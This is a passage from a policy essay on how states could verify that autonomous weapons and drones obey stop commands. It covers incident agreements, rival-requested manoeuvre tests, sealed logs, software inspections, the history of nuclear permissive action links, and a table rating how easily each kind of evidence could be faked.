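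Behaviour that a rival can observe for itself is better evidence. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together. A modern version could specify how an uncrewed boat should respond when a warship signals it to keep away, and each side could watch whether the other's boats complied.

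Such an agreement might also include a test of control. When a drone strays, the neighbour could use a hotline to request a manoeuvre, such as a turn to the south and then a climb of 300 metres. If radar shows the drone doing this within a minute, its owner almost certainly has a working link to it. The neighbour learns nothing about the link's frequency or encryption keys. But the drone might still attack afterwards, and the test is no help if jamming caused the drone to stray.

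Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealed records in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), so that a state could show later that a person had controlled an attack. For stop commands, a similar scheme might work as follows:

1. The weapon records the sensor picture, the operator's commands and its own response.
2. A computer calculates a fingerprint of the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character.
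3. The state gives the fingerprint to an international body and keeps the record secret.
4. After an incident, or at random, the body asks to see a particular record and checks it against the fingerprint.

The fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the record since the state handed the fingerprint over. The record could already have been false by then, and the state might also leave out an embarrassing attack. If the weapon numbered its records, any gaps would be visible, provided nobody had tampered with the counter. If five of 100 records are false and the body asks for 20 at random, it has about a two-thirds chance of getting at least one false one, but it still has to recognise it as false.

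Inspectors from a neutral body could compare the software on a weapon with a version they had seen tested. The weapon's owner would worry that the inspectors' equipment might copy the software. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with warheads, and from 2007 Britain and Norway worked on a measuring device that would give only a yes or no answer. A comparable device for drones could confirm a match without displaying code. The result would apply only to that drone on that day, and few armies would let inspectors visit the front during a war.

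Research on verifying AI agreements is of limited help here because much of it concerns the training of very large models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, considers methods such as satellite imagery, energy monitoring and inspections of data centres and chip factories. A data centre that draws as much electricity as a town is hard to hide, but a drone's processor may use less power than a light bulb. These methods might therefore detect where a government trains a model but not whether the drone running it obeys a stop command.

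### Sharing nuclear locks with rivals

Rivals have occasionally helped each other control dangerous weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming the weapon. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The United States gained if a Soviet officer couldn't start a nuclear war alone, and it could explain the idea without giving away the design.

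The United States was more cautious about sharing the hardware. In the 1990s it turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks because it feared revealing too much about its own weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had helped Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal after 2001 but had not provided the locks. Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a secret kill switch, and buyers of the F-35 later had a similar worry.

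Political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines these cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that rivals can share simple safety ideas fairly easily, whereas sharing complex devices requires engineers to work closely together, which takes much more trust. By that reasoning, governments could share general rules for stopping AI weapons, such as keeping the stop mechanism independent of the main software and never letting the weapon restart automatically. Each country could then build its own version without foreign parts or keys. This would make accidents less likely on both sides, but it wouldn't prove that either side had followed the rules.

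Even a working lock may not be used properly. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, an inspector could have confirmed that every missile had a working lock without discovering that the locks provided almost no protection. An AI system's off switch would also pass inspection if it worked, even if crews had orders to ignore it.

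### How easily each kind of evidence could be faked

| Evidence | Main audience | What it supports | How easily a government could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Adversaries and the public | What the government says it intends | Very easily |
| Staged demonstration | Legislators | The weapon can stop under conditions its owner chose | Easily |
| Annual report or waiver notice | Legislators | Officials approved the weapon or waived its review | Easily, though officials who lie to Congress risk prosecution |
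| Summary of a legal review | Allies | Lawyers found a lawful use, perhaps on conditions | Easily, unless the ally sees the test results |
| Certificate for a named software version | Allies | An assessor accepted that version | With some effort, and an update can make it out of date |
| Sealed log | Adversaries | Nobody altered the record after sealing | With some effort, by recording false data at the start |
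| Software inspection | Adversaries | The weapon ran the agreed software that day | With difficulty on the day, but easily afterwards |
| Manoeuvre requested by a rival | Adversaries | The owner controls that drone at that moment | With difficulty |
| Lost-link exercise on the host's radar | Host countries | The drone goes where its owner promised | With difficulty, if the host picks the drone and the time |
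| Trial from an ally's own console | Allies | The stop works on the ally's network | With difficulty, if the ally picks the weapon |
| Tests under conditions set by an outside auditor | Legislators | How often the stop works | With great difficulty, if the auditor sees every result |
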